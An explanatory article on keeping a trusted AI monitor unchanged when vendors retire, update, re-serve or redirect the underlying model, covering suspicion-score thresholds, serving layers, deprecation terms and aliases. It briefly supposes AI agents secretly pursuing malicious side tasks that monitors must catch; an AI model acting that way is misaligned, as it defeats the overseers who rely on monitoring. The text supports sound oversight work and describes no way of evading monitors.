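# Keeping an AI monitor fixed when its vendor retires, updates or re-serves the model

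## What it means for a monitor to be frozen

In AI safety, a monitor is a language model that reads what another model writes or does and gives each output or action a suspicion score. Companies that run AI agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, use monitors because agents act far more often than people can check. Developers often use an older, weaker model as the monitor, one they judge too limited or too well tested to be secretly working against them. Such a model is usually called a trusted monitor.

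A monitor is frozen if it has not changed since the tests used to judge it. But a language model served over the internet is a combination of the model itself and the software and hardware that run it, and one part can change while the rest stay the same. So anyone who claims that a monitor is frozen has to say which parts have not changed.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, put the arrangement in symbols. The monitor M receives the user's task x and some view T′ of the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of its actions and of the results that came back. It returns a score s = M(x, T′). A hidden label y is 1 if the agent pursued a malicious side task and 0 if it did not. When s is greater than a threshold q, the monitor raises an alarm and the case goes to a human supervisor. Two things can go wrong, and each has its rate:

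- false-positive rate = Pr[s > q | y = 0], the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm
- miss rate = Pr[s ≤ q | y = 1], the share of malicious cases that raise none

Human review time is limited, so the operators set the false alarm rate first. They decide what share α of harmless cases they have time to review, run the monitor on trajectories they know to be harmless, and set the threshold q so that no more than α of the scores are above it. With α at 5% and 1,000 harmless trajectories, they set q so that 50 scores are above it. The miss rate is then the share of malicious trajectories that score at or below q. If two monitors have the same α, the one with the lower miss rate is better.

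The value of q is set on the scale of the scores the monitor gave at calibration. If the monitor later scores every case a little lower, both error rates change because q stays the same. Ben-Levi and colleagues also assume that their monitor is aligned and reliable. That is reasonable in a study of detection methods, but an operator needs reasons to believe it that still hold after any change to the monitor since testing.

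### From weights to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. Temperature is the setting for how randomly the software picks. In the notation of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a token i with logit zᵢ has at temperature T the probability

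P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Logprobs by convention refer to T = 1.

Suppose a monitor answers with a single digit, either a 3 with a logit of 2 or an 8 with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the 3 has a probability of 0.73 (logprob −0.31) and the 8 has 0.27 (logprob −1.31). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the 3 to 0.88, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.62. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token, and this monitor answers 3 every time as long as the logits don't change. An operator who can see the logprobs may prefer to average the digits weighted by their probabilities, which gives about 4.3 at temperature 1 and reflects small changes that the printed digit doesn't show.

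The weights (the numbers learned in training) are one layer of a served model. The other layers lie between the weights and the endpoint, which is the address and model name to which a customer sends requests. These layers help determine the logits, and also what the customer receives for a given set of logits.

| Layer | What it does | How a change can reach a monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers from which the model computes its logits | Further training, or another model's weights, moves the logits |
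| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and turns tokens back into text | The same transcript enters as different tokens, or the same token comes back as different text |
| Prompt template | Wraps each request in markers and fixed text that the model expects | Extra text enters every request |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | A new line about caution or tone makes scores harsher or milder |
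| Sampling settings | Set the temperature and exclude improbable tokens | Scores scatter more or less widely |
| Precision | Sets how many bits each number occupies | Coarser rounding moves the logits |
| Inference engine | Carries out the computation | A new version sums in another order, or has a bug |
| Hardware | Runs the engine | Other chips round differently |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of many servers | Some requests land on a server with another configuration |
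| Filters | Check requests and answers separately from the model | A refusal comes back in place of a score |

A customer normally controls the system prompt and the temperature, and the vendor controls most of the rest. Even the less conspicuous layers can change. Chauvin and colleagues saw the returned tokens change at one endpoint of the hosting company Chutes while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. The prompt template of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, normally inserts a date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that test runs spanning two calendar days therefore gave the model different inputs under nominally identical settings. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs on different chips when the outputs would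 otherwise have matched. In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

Vendor filters matter more to the operator of a monitor than to most customers, because a monitor has to read suspicious text. If the vendor tightens a filter, it may block the transcripts that matter most for monitoring.

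The usual health checks may not detect any of this. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint can stay up and answer quickly while the model behind it effectively becomes a different one.

### Three degrees of sameness

Two copies of a monitor have the same weights if their files of learned numbers match bit for bit. Anyone who holds both files can compare them in minutes, but copies with the same weights can still behave differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, have performed differently at different hosting companies, which is consistent with differences in templates, precision and serving software. In December 2025, Leshin's group saw an example when their change detector flagged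 an endpoint at the hosting company Parasail. Parasail's team confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Nothing in that account suggests that the weights changed, but the answers had shifted enough for a statistical test to detect.

A monitor can be frozen in the sense that its output distribution stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues count two endpoints as equivalent if and only if the distribution of responses is the same for every prompt. Individual responses may still differ. When the team sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs varied from request to request around a steady average. A monitor that behaved this way could give the same transcript slightly different scores on Monday and Tuesday and still count as frozen in this sense. No tester can send every prompt, so in practice a claim of equivalence holds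 only for the prompts that were tested. That is awkward for a monitor because the malicious inputs it has to judge correctly are rare and may look little like the test prompts.

The strictest standard for a frozen monitor is that it returns the same text, token for token, for the same request. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to server load, which changes how many requests the machine processes together and therefore how it rounds numbers. Nowrin's university slides on the experiment, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, report that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With software that computes each request the same way whatever the load, all 1,000 outputs matched. Fixing the seed of the random-number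 generator does not solve the problem either, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Even under a fixed load, the chip can change the output. Cooper and colleagues report that the same weights, prompt and software at temperature zero produce different text on different models of GPU, the processors that run most language models.

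Identical outputs are the easiest thing to check from outside, but they are usually the wrong requirement. A monitor's error rates are averages over many cases, so they still describe it if its scores vary from run to run in the same way they did during testing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 and 1 but a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters less for a monitor that gives one score a probability close to 1. Exact repetition does matter to an operator who must replay an old decision for an auditor. Matching outputs on a test set also don't prove that the weights match, since a lightly altered model may well pick the same top token on every prompt in the set.

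### Two kinds of trust

Operators trust that a monitor is not working against them, and they trust the error rates they measured for it. The two kinds of trust rest on different evidence, and different events invalidate that evidence.

Operators' trust that a model is not working against them rests mainly on its weights and their origin: who trained the model and how, what it could not do in capability tests, and how it has behaved over a long period of use. If the file is the same and its history is known, moving it to another chip gives little reason to think that the model has acquired a hidden aim. But the system prompt also matters, and someone can change it without touching the weights. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X used a version of the chatbot Grok running on a modified system prompt. Explanations at the time blamed rogue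 employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An operator who trusts a monitor's intentions is therefore also trusting whoever can edit its system prompt.

Measured error rates depend on every layer in the table, because every layer helped produce the test scores. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and aims for the same response quality on all of them, but a threshold needs more than equal quality. Two equally sensible answers can score the same transcript at 62 and 58, and with q at 60 only the 62 raises an alarm. The vendor's own checks may also miss a real fault. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting in August 2025, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A monitor that outputs only a number cannot recover this way, because it writes nothing after the number.

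The three causes of change differ in what they damage. A serving change, in which the same weights run on different software or hardware or at a different precision, affects the monitor's error rates. What the operators knew about the model's training and limits still applies, even under quantization, which stores the tested weights with fewer bits. The effect on the error rates ranges from too small to measure to very large, and the operator cannot tell which from the announcement of an upgrade, if there is one.

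If another model answers under the same name, operators lose the basis for both kinds of trust. The vendor may have pointed the name at a newer version, or set up a redirect, which sends requests for one named model to a different one. The scores keep arriving in the expected format, but the evidence about training and limits describes the old model, and the threshold was set for the old model's scores. The new model may also be more capable than the operators would have accepted in a trusted monitor. Of the three causes, this one does the most damage relative to how noticeable it is.

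Retirement, the day on which requests to the model start to fail, is at least easy to notice. Everything the operators learned about the old monitor remains true, but they can no longer call the model. A replacement needs its own evidence of both kinds, and until that exists the operators have either an untested monitor or none.

### Developer and customer

How exposed an operator is to these events depends on who holds the weights. A developer that uses its own older model to check its newer one decides when the older model stops running, and can keep using it after retiring it for everyone else. An outside customer only rents access, so it has no copy of the weights to run once the vendor retires the model.

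Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi reported having seen no other AI laboratory go this far. Yet Anthropic says in the same commitments that it must still retire public access to models, because the cost of serving old ones grows roughly in line with their number. The promise therefore secures a monitor used by a team inside Anthropic, but a customer can lose access to a model whose weights still exist. Anthropic can make exceptions at its discretion. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026 but kept it open to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to programmers. In *An update on our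 model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declines to promise the same for every later model.

Redirects work the same way. A developer can bypass the public name and load the model file it wants, but a customer can only request the model by name.

Serving changes can affect both developers and their customers. The faults of August 2025 arose at a developer that had trained the weights and managed the infrastructure itself. Unlike its customers, who could report that answers seemed worse, the developer could inspect the serving system, so its engineers could trace each fault and undo the change that had caused it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four vendors about changes they suspected, two did not answer and the other two said they could not share details.

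Even a developer that holds an old monitor's weights and runs them on current chips and software should not expect outputs identical to those in the original tests. Like a customer, it would have to measure whether the distribution of the monitor's scores is still close enough to the original for the old threshold to work.

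## How long a hosted monitor can be kept

Vendors publish terms for retiring models, which customers can use to work out when a hosted monitor might become unavailable. These terms matter more for trusted monitors than for most other uses of hosted models, because operators prefer older models for this role and vendors generally retire those first.

### Reading the terms

The most important figure is the notice period, the minimum time between deprecation (the announcement that the vendor will withdraw a model) and retirement. Some vendors also give a floor, a date before which they do not plan to retire the model. As long as the vendor has announced nothing, the earliest date on which a model should stop is

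E = max(F, t + N)

where F is the floor, t is today's date and N is the notice period. If there is no floor, E is simply t + N.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a notice period of at least 60 days for publicly released models and lists a "not sooner than" retirement date for each current model, about a year after its release. Anthropic labels these dates tentative, so they are not guaranteed. The date is September 22, 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5 and was October 15, 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic kept serving Haiku 4.5 after that date, but users then had only the notice period to rely on. If Anthropic had given notice on December 3, 2026, it could have retired the model on February 1, 2027.

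OpenAI guarantees no minimum lifetime for its models but gives longer notice before retiring them. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, such as those adapted for chat or coding. It may retire preview models, which have "preview" in their names, with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods, in which case customers get as much notice as is reasonably possible, according to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

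Google's terms for the Gemini API are the hardest to plan around. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises advance notice, but sets no minimum notice period. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 as a full product, not a preview. On October 8, 56 days later, it announced that it had deprecated the model and that requests now went to a newer one. The release notes contain no earlier warning.

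On September 18, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as not deprecated and available "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, on November 2, and began redirecting its requests on December 1. Gemini 4 Argon was released on October 13, and Google is due to start redirecting requests for it on December 15, after two weeks' notice.

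Vendors define labels such as "legacy" and "deprecated" differently, so only the dates can be compared across vendors. At Anthropic, a "legacy" model gets no more updates and might be deprecated later. On Amazon's cloud platform, a legacy model is already scheduled for retirement. In Microsoft's terms of July 2025, a "deprecated" model is one that new customers can no longer use.

### From retirement date to usable life

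Suppose an operator requires its monitor to be at least a year older than the newest models. The large vendors now release models so often that the newest one is rarely more than a few weeks old, so in practice the monitor itself has to be about a year old. Its usable life U is then

U = R − (S + L)

where R is the retirement date, S is the date of the snapshot (a model version that the vendor names separately and says it will not update) and L is the required lag.

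Claude Sonnet 4.5's snapshot is dated September 29, 2025, and Anthropic retired it 427 days later, on November 30, 2026. With a lag of 365 days, the model qualified as a monitor on September 29, 2026 and could serve for 62 days. Anthropic sent the retirement notice the next day, September 30, so the operator would have had to look for a replacement during almost all of those 62 days.

The table shows the same calculation for other models, counting from the date in the snapshot's name or, for Google's models, from release. Some of the retirements have not happened yet. For the Gemini models, the retirement date is the day Google began sending requests elsewhere.

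| Model and starting date | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice | Days of life | Days usable with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 13, 2026) | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 5, 2025) | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 | 365 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (March 17, 2026) | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 182 | 380 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 14, 2025) | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 | 397 | 32 |
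| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29, 2025) | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | 427 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 1, 2025) | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 | 447 | 82 |
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | 491 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 17, 2025) | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 | 532 | 167 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 14, 2025) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 640 | 275 |

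Claude Opus 4.1 would have been useless under this rule, since Anthropic retired it on the day it qualified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that an operator might well choose for reading large numbers of transcripts, would have 15 days of use before retirement.

The result depends heavily on the lag. Sonnet 4.5 is usable for 245 days if the operator accepts a lag of six months, but never if it insists on 18 months. Among the retired Claude models with a date in their names, only Claude Haiku 3 lasted more than two years on Anthropic's own service.

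Operators can calibrate a model during its first year, before it is old enough to use, so the tests need not take up any of the 62 days.

They can also plan a series of monitors, each replacing the last, but the series may have gaps. After Anthropic retires Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, the next Claude model to turn one year old is Opus 4.6, on February 5. For the two weeks between, Haiku 4.5 is the only Claude model on Anthropic's own service that meets the rule, and its floor has already passed.

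### The same model on another platform

Cloud platforms that host other companies' models often set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates apply only to platforms it operates, so a customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has to follow Amazon's schedule. For models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, AWS promises in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* at least 12 months on the platform and at least six months between the start of legacy status and retirement.

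Under these terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays on Bedrock until April 8, 2027, which gives it a life of 556 days and raises its usable life from 62 days to 191. Opus 4.1 stays until January 8, 2027, which gives it a usable life of 156 days, where it had none at Anthropic.

The extra months on Bedrock come with conditions. New customers cannot start using a model once it has legacy status, which Sonnet 4.5 got on October 8, 2026. A customer who first heard of Anthropic's decision on September 30 had eight days to set up the model there. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity, so an operator who keeps a spare monitor on Bedrock should send it requests regularly. Customers should also expect the model's provider to set a higher price for at least the last three months.

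A model can enter Legacy status after only six months on Bedrock. An operator would therefore do better to start using a model soon after release, since it may be closed to new users by the time it is a year old. Moving a monitor from Anthropic's endpoint to Bedrock also changes how the model is served, so the operator should recheck the threshold.

For models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's card, which lists the legacy period (six months or 45 days) and any earliest end date. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum life on Bedrock and is subject to OpenAI's own terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. A host can also drop a model whose weights are public. AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2026, although anyone with enough hardware can still run it.

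A cloud platform can retire a model before or after the developer does. Microsoft's schedule for Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, keeps GPT-4.1 available until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. But it scheduled one GPT-4o snapshot to retire on October 1, 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice if it finds security or compliance problems.

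Google has separate retirement schedules for the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access one month before that date. Google Cloud kept each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash for exactly one year. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer with a fine-tuned model pointed out that Google listed no shutdown date for the base model on the Gemini API but listed October 20, 2026 on Google Cloud. A report of a monitor's retirement date should therefore name the platform as well as the model.

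### A notice shorter than the stated minimum

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both models on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's six-month minimum notice seems to apply to these models, because none has "preview" in its name and none is a chat, coding or research variant like those OpenAI gives as examples for its three-month minimum.

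None of the earlier notices that OpenAI published explains the difference. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT but that nothing was changing in the API, through which other companies' software calls the models. In April OpenAI emailed developers a long list of shutdowns, which a member of its developer forum copied into the thread *Deprecation notice*. The list includes an older GPT-4o snapshot and GPT-4.1 nano but none of the models in the October notice. OpenAI's August list still gave no shutdown date for those models.

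The company's terms allow a shorter notice period for safety or compliance reasons, but its deprecations page lists no such reason for these models. On October 30, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came without the required notice, and no one had replied by mid-November.

So OpenAI appears to have given half the notice it promises in its policy, and it has not published its reasons. An operator would be wise to plan for three months' notice with any OpenAI model, and to ask for a longer notice period in its contract if replacing the monitor would take longer.

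The announcements can also contain mistakes. The April email listed an October shutdown date for a GPT-4 snapshot that OpenAI had already shut down in March, as a user pointed out in the same thread. Operators can reduce the risk of missing a notice by checking several channels. OpenAI emails active customers, and its API can return each model's shutdown date, which an operator's software could check daily. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API but tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

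### Fine-tuned monitors

Some operators improve a monitor by fine-tuning it, or training a vendor's model further on their own examples, such as transcripts people labeled malicious or harmless. The fine-tuned model runs on the vendor's servers and depends on the base model.

OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. According to a user in *Deprecation notice*, earlier documentation exempted fine-tuned models, so fine-tuned versions of a GPT-3.5 snapshot that OpenAI shut down in September 2024 had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. An operator who built a monitor under the old rule could have expected it to keep running indefinitely after its base model was shut down.

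OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never used the service. On July 2, it excluded organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer can start a new training job.

In July 2026, a user in the same thread listed the models that would remain after all the shutdowns announced by then. The list marked four as open to fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI has since scheduled all four to shut down on January 14, 2027. If the list was complete, a customer who fine-tunes a monitor just before the deadline can use it for little more than a week and then cannot rebuild it on any base model at OpenAI.

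Other hosts offer only limited help. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, about 11 weeks after OpenAI's end date. But customers had to start fine-tuning there by March 31, 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced the shutdown. On Bedrock, existing fine-tuned models keep working while their base model has legacy status, but AWS does not allow new fine-tuning jobs on it, so an operator who finds a weakness in a monitor during that period cannot fix it by further training.

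When a vendor retires a fine-tuned monitor, the operator still has the training examples and can use them to fine-tune another base model. The result is a new monitor, which needs its own tests.

### Why vendors retire models, and who keeps access

The main reason vendors give for retiring models is capacity. A model that answers requests at any hour has to stay loaded on chips that the vendor could use for newer models. Anthropic retires models to make room for new releases. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. OpenAI instead mentioned reliability and a simpler choice of models in its April email, and in its September 2025 notice it said that use of the affected models was declining.

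A vendor has little financial reason to keep serving a model that only a few safety teams still call, however much those teams depend on it, because the model takes up chips and brings in little money. Anthropic does acknowledge that retiring a model forces users to migrate, deprives researchers of a model they were studying, and poses risks to safety and to the model's welfare.

A few customers can keep access after retirement. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to pay for reserved servers ("dedicated capacity") after a model's shutdown date. Its deprecations page gives no price or conditions and refers customers to the sales team. AWS cuts off a model at the end of its life unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. The customer needs to make any such arrangement before the shutdown. For a monitor, the arrangement should name the exact snapshot,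 set an end date and specify whether the vendor may change the software that runs the model.

Anthropic's continued service of Claude Opus 3 is the most generous public example of a vendor keeping an old model available. Anthropic says it intends to grant API access liberally to those who ask, but it chose Opus 3 for its unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. An operator whose monitor is a more ordinary model, such as a small, cheap one, has little reason to expect the same treatment.

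Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its public models does not solve the problem either, because it does not require the company to run old models for customers or let them download the weights. thezvi welcomed the commitment but wrote that much work remained to find practical ways to keep some access to older models.

Preserving a model's weights makes it possible for the model to return. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, it could rerun an old monitor itself, for example to investigate a disputed decision, but a customer would have to persuade the company to do so. Both options are too slow for daily monitoring, because an agent's actions still have to be checked the day after its monitor is retired.

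## What a pinned model name fixes and what it leaves open

While a vendor still serves a monitor, the operator requests it by name, and that name is usually the operator's only control over which model answers. An operator who wants the same model every time pins the name, which means choosing one that the vendor has promised not to point to another version. That promise generally covers the weights but not the software around them. Hosts have also redirected requests to different models even when the requested name looked specific.

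### Snapshots, aliases and "latest"

A snapshot name such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 refers to one version of a model. An alias such as gpt-realtime-mini refers to whichever snapshot the vendor currently assigns to it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved this alias to a newer snapshot on January 13, 2026 and told customers who needed the earlier one to request it by its dated name. The move gave customers who used the alias a new model without any change to their code, but did not affect those who already used the dated name.

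*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on some tasks. OpenAI had labeled the two versions of each model with different dates, so the study shows what can happen to a customer who uses an alias, not that a model drifts under a pinned name.

Names containing "latest" are aliases that the vendor expects to point to a new model often. OpenAI's chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It also calls chat-latest a "snapshot", so operators can't rely on that word alone to tell them that a model is fixed.

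An alias doesn't always point to the newest version either. In *Clarification needed*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed which snapshots OpenAI's aliases pointed to at the time. According to that list, gpt-4o still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released a newer one that November.

The thread began with a customer who used gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 to classify large volumes of text, much as a monitor does. The customer asked whether switching to the alias gpt-5-mini would keep the service running after OpenAI shut down the dated model. Another user replied that the alias points to the dated model. Anthropic's retirement notices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cover the short name as well as the dated one. Even if a vendor kept an alias working by pointing it to a successor, the operator would have a different monitor.

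Anthropic's aliases are easy to confuse with its newer snapshot names. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and also offered shorter aliases, which it typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to its *Models overview* in 2025. Snapshot names since then have had no date, but each still refers to a single snapshot. Anthropic does not update that snapshot's weights or configuration, and any updated version gets a new name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that an undated name of this kind leads to the latest version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although the similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. A software rule that accepts only dated names would reject every current Claude model from 4.6 on.

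An operator who is unsure about a name can look it up through one of Anthropic's endpoints, which takes a name or alias and returns the model's ID and release date.

### What can change under a fixed name

Anthropic says that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, but the infrastructure that serves them can change. This infrastructure includes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and Anthropic says that updates to it occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. If a customer notices an unexpected difference although the model name hasn't changed, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

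This promise is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2025 *The next generation of Claude Models*, which said that snapshots with the same date were identical on all platforms and never changed. The newer wording fits the serving faults of August 2025 better. But Anthropic doesn't define "minor", and even a small difference matters for scores near a monitor's threshold.

Microsoft promises more, describing the weights and interfaces of generally available models on Azure as fixed. It also says that security patches to the software running them don't affect outputs, but it doesn't mention new hardware or changes made for speed. For preview models, Microsoft warns that even the weights might change.

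Two entries in OpenAI's changelog describe such changes. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that changes to its inference software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and that the weights were the same. OpenAI didn't say in the entry whether the outputs were also the same. On March 13, it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the language model can process. It told customers that quality might improve for some uses and that they didn't need to do anything.

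A monitor that reads screenshots of an agent's work needs new tests when its image understanding improves. The entry lists no new snapshot, so it gave customers no separate name they could use to keep the old encoder.

### When requests succeed but another model answers

Anthropic's API returns error 404 for a retired model, and Azure returns 410. But if requests are redirected to a new model, they keep succeeding. If the new model gives lower scores, the monitor raises fewer alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for better behavior by the agents.

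An error protects the operator only if the surrounding software stops the agent's action or calls a person when a score is missing. If the software lets the action through whenever the monitor returns no score, retirement can go unnoticed too.

Some hosts redirect requests under published rules. Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, sets out its rules in *Deprecations*. It treats a release as an upgrade if the release resembles the old model in at least one listed way, such as belonging to the same architecture family, and has none of the features that define a new model:

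- a change in the kind of input or task, or in the architecture
- a large shift in behavior
- an "experimental" label from the developer
- a price change of more than 10%
- benchmark results that meaningfully change what the model is suited to
- changes to safety policy or system prompt that noticeably affect outputs

When Together AI upgrades a model, it redirects requests to the upgrade after three days' notice. When it releases a new model instead, it serves both versions for two weeks and then withdraws the old one. Customers have to change the model name in their requests themselves in that case.

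While these rules suit a customer who wants a chatbot to keep working, they suit a monitor poorly because an upgrade can include safety tuning or further training, and either can change how suspicious a model rates a transcript.

Together AI also seems to apply the rules loosely. It redirects Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which it describes as an upgraded version from the same lineage. Going by their names, the replacement is twice the size, with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. A newer model that much larger would probably do meaningfully better on benchmarks, which should have made it a new model under the company's own rules. An operator who chose the smaller model as a trusted monitor partly for its limits would now be relying on a model without those limits.

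Together AI says customers who need an original version can always run it on a dedicated endpoint, meaning servers reserved for one customer. However, it doesn't offer dedicated endpoints on demand for DeepSeek-R1, which is on the redirect list, so a customer would have to request a monthly reservation. The redirects can also go out of date. The list still redirects DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.1, which the company removed from its shared service on May 14, 2026.

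Hosts may retire the same model in different ways. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* announced that from May 30, 2026 the company would answer requests for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with the more expensive Kimi K2.6. Together AI removed K2.5 from its shared service on May 21 and lists no redirect for it. So a monitor built on K2.5 would have stopped working at Together AI. At Cloudflare it would have kept returning scores, but from K2.6, and an operator who missed the announcement might have first noticed the change from a higher bill.

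### Azure's upgrade settings

On Azure, the customer can choose between a redirect and an error. Customers there send requests to a deployment, their own named installation of a model, and each deployment has an upgrade policy. Microsoft offers three:

- *Upgrade once new default version becomes available.* The deployment moves as soon as Microsoft makes a newer version the default. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice, and customers can switch back until the old version retires.
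- *Once the current version expires.* The deployment keeps its version until retirement and then moves to the next one.
- *Opt out of automatic model version upgrades.* The deployment keeps its version until retirement, after which requests fail.

The last option is the right one for a monitor, but a customer may not get it automatically. A Microsoft employee answering Gusain (2024), in *Version update*, quoted documentation listing the first policy as the default. An operator who never checked the setting could therefore have lost the tested model long before it retired.

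On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o and moved Standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1, which came out 18 months after the older of the two. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on Standard deployments before and added it in eight regions as part of the upgrade, so customers could not try it there first. A deployment named "gpt-4o-monitor" could have been running GPT-5.1 the next morning under the same name.

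The policies do not cover every deployment. Microsoft never automatically upgrades provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve capacity. Customers using preview models cannot opt out of upgrades. When Microsoft retires a preview model, it moves them to a replacement with at least 30 days' notice, or shuts the model down if there is no replacement.

Azure also has a model router, which chooses a model for each request from a pool. InfoQ (2026) reports that, by default, the router accepts changes to the pool as they arrive. Every response includes the name of the chosen model, so an operator could sort the scores by model. But a monitor needs a single model, because a threshold set for one would not suit the others.

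### Google's redirect of a dated preview

A date in the model name did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro customers from a change of model in May 2025. On May 6, Google released a new preview, 05-06. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the earlier preview, 03-25, now pointed to the new one and that customers didn't need to do anything. This notice appeared on the day of the release, near the end of a post about better coding.

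Developers objected to the redirect. H_Express (2025), in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, argued that a date in a name tells customers to expect a fixed version, and asked Google to redirect only names marked "latest". Other users replied that Google had warned that preview models could change without notice, and that nobody should have built a product on one. Google's terms did allow the redirect. Operators should check a model's release stage as well as its name, since a dated preview may have weaker guarantees than an undated production model.

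The redirect caused problems that would also matter for a monitor. One developer reported in the thread that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code, even though the model name in the responses was 05-06. A third would have preferred the endpoint to go offline, because then the cause would have been obvious.

According to H_Express, the team behind the Aider coding benchmark found an error in its published cost figures for the March model but could no longer rerun the tests to correct them. A monitor's operator would have the same problem if they discovered a gap in the original tests after a redirect.

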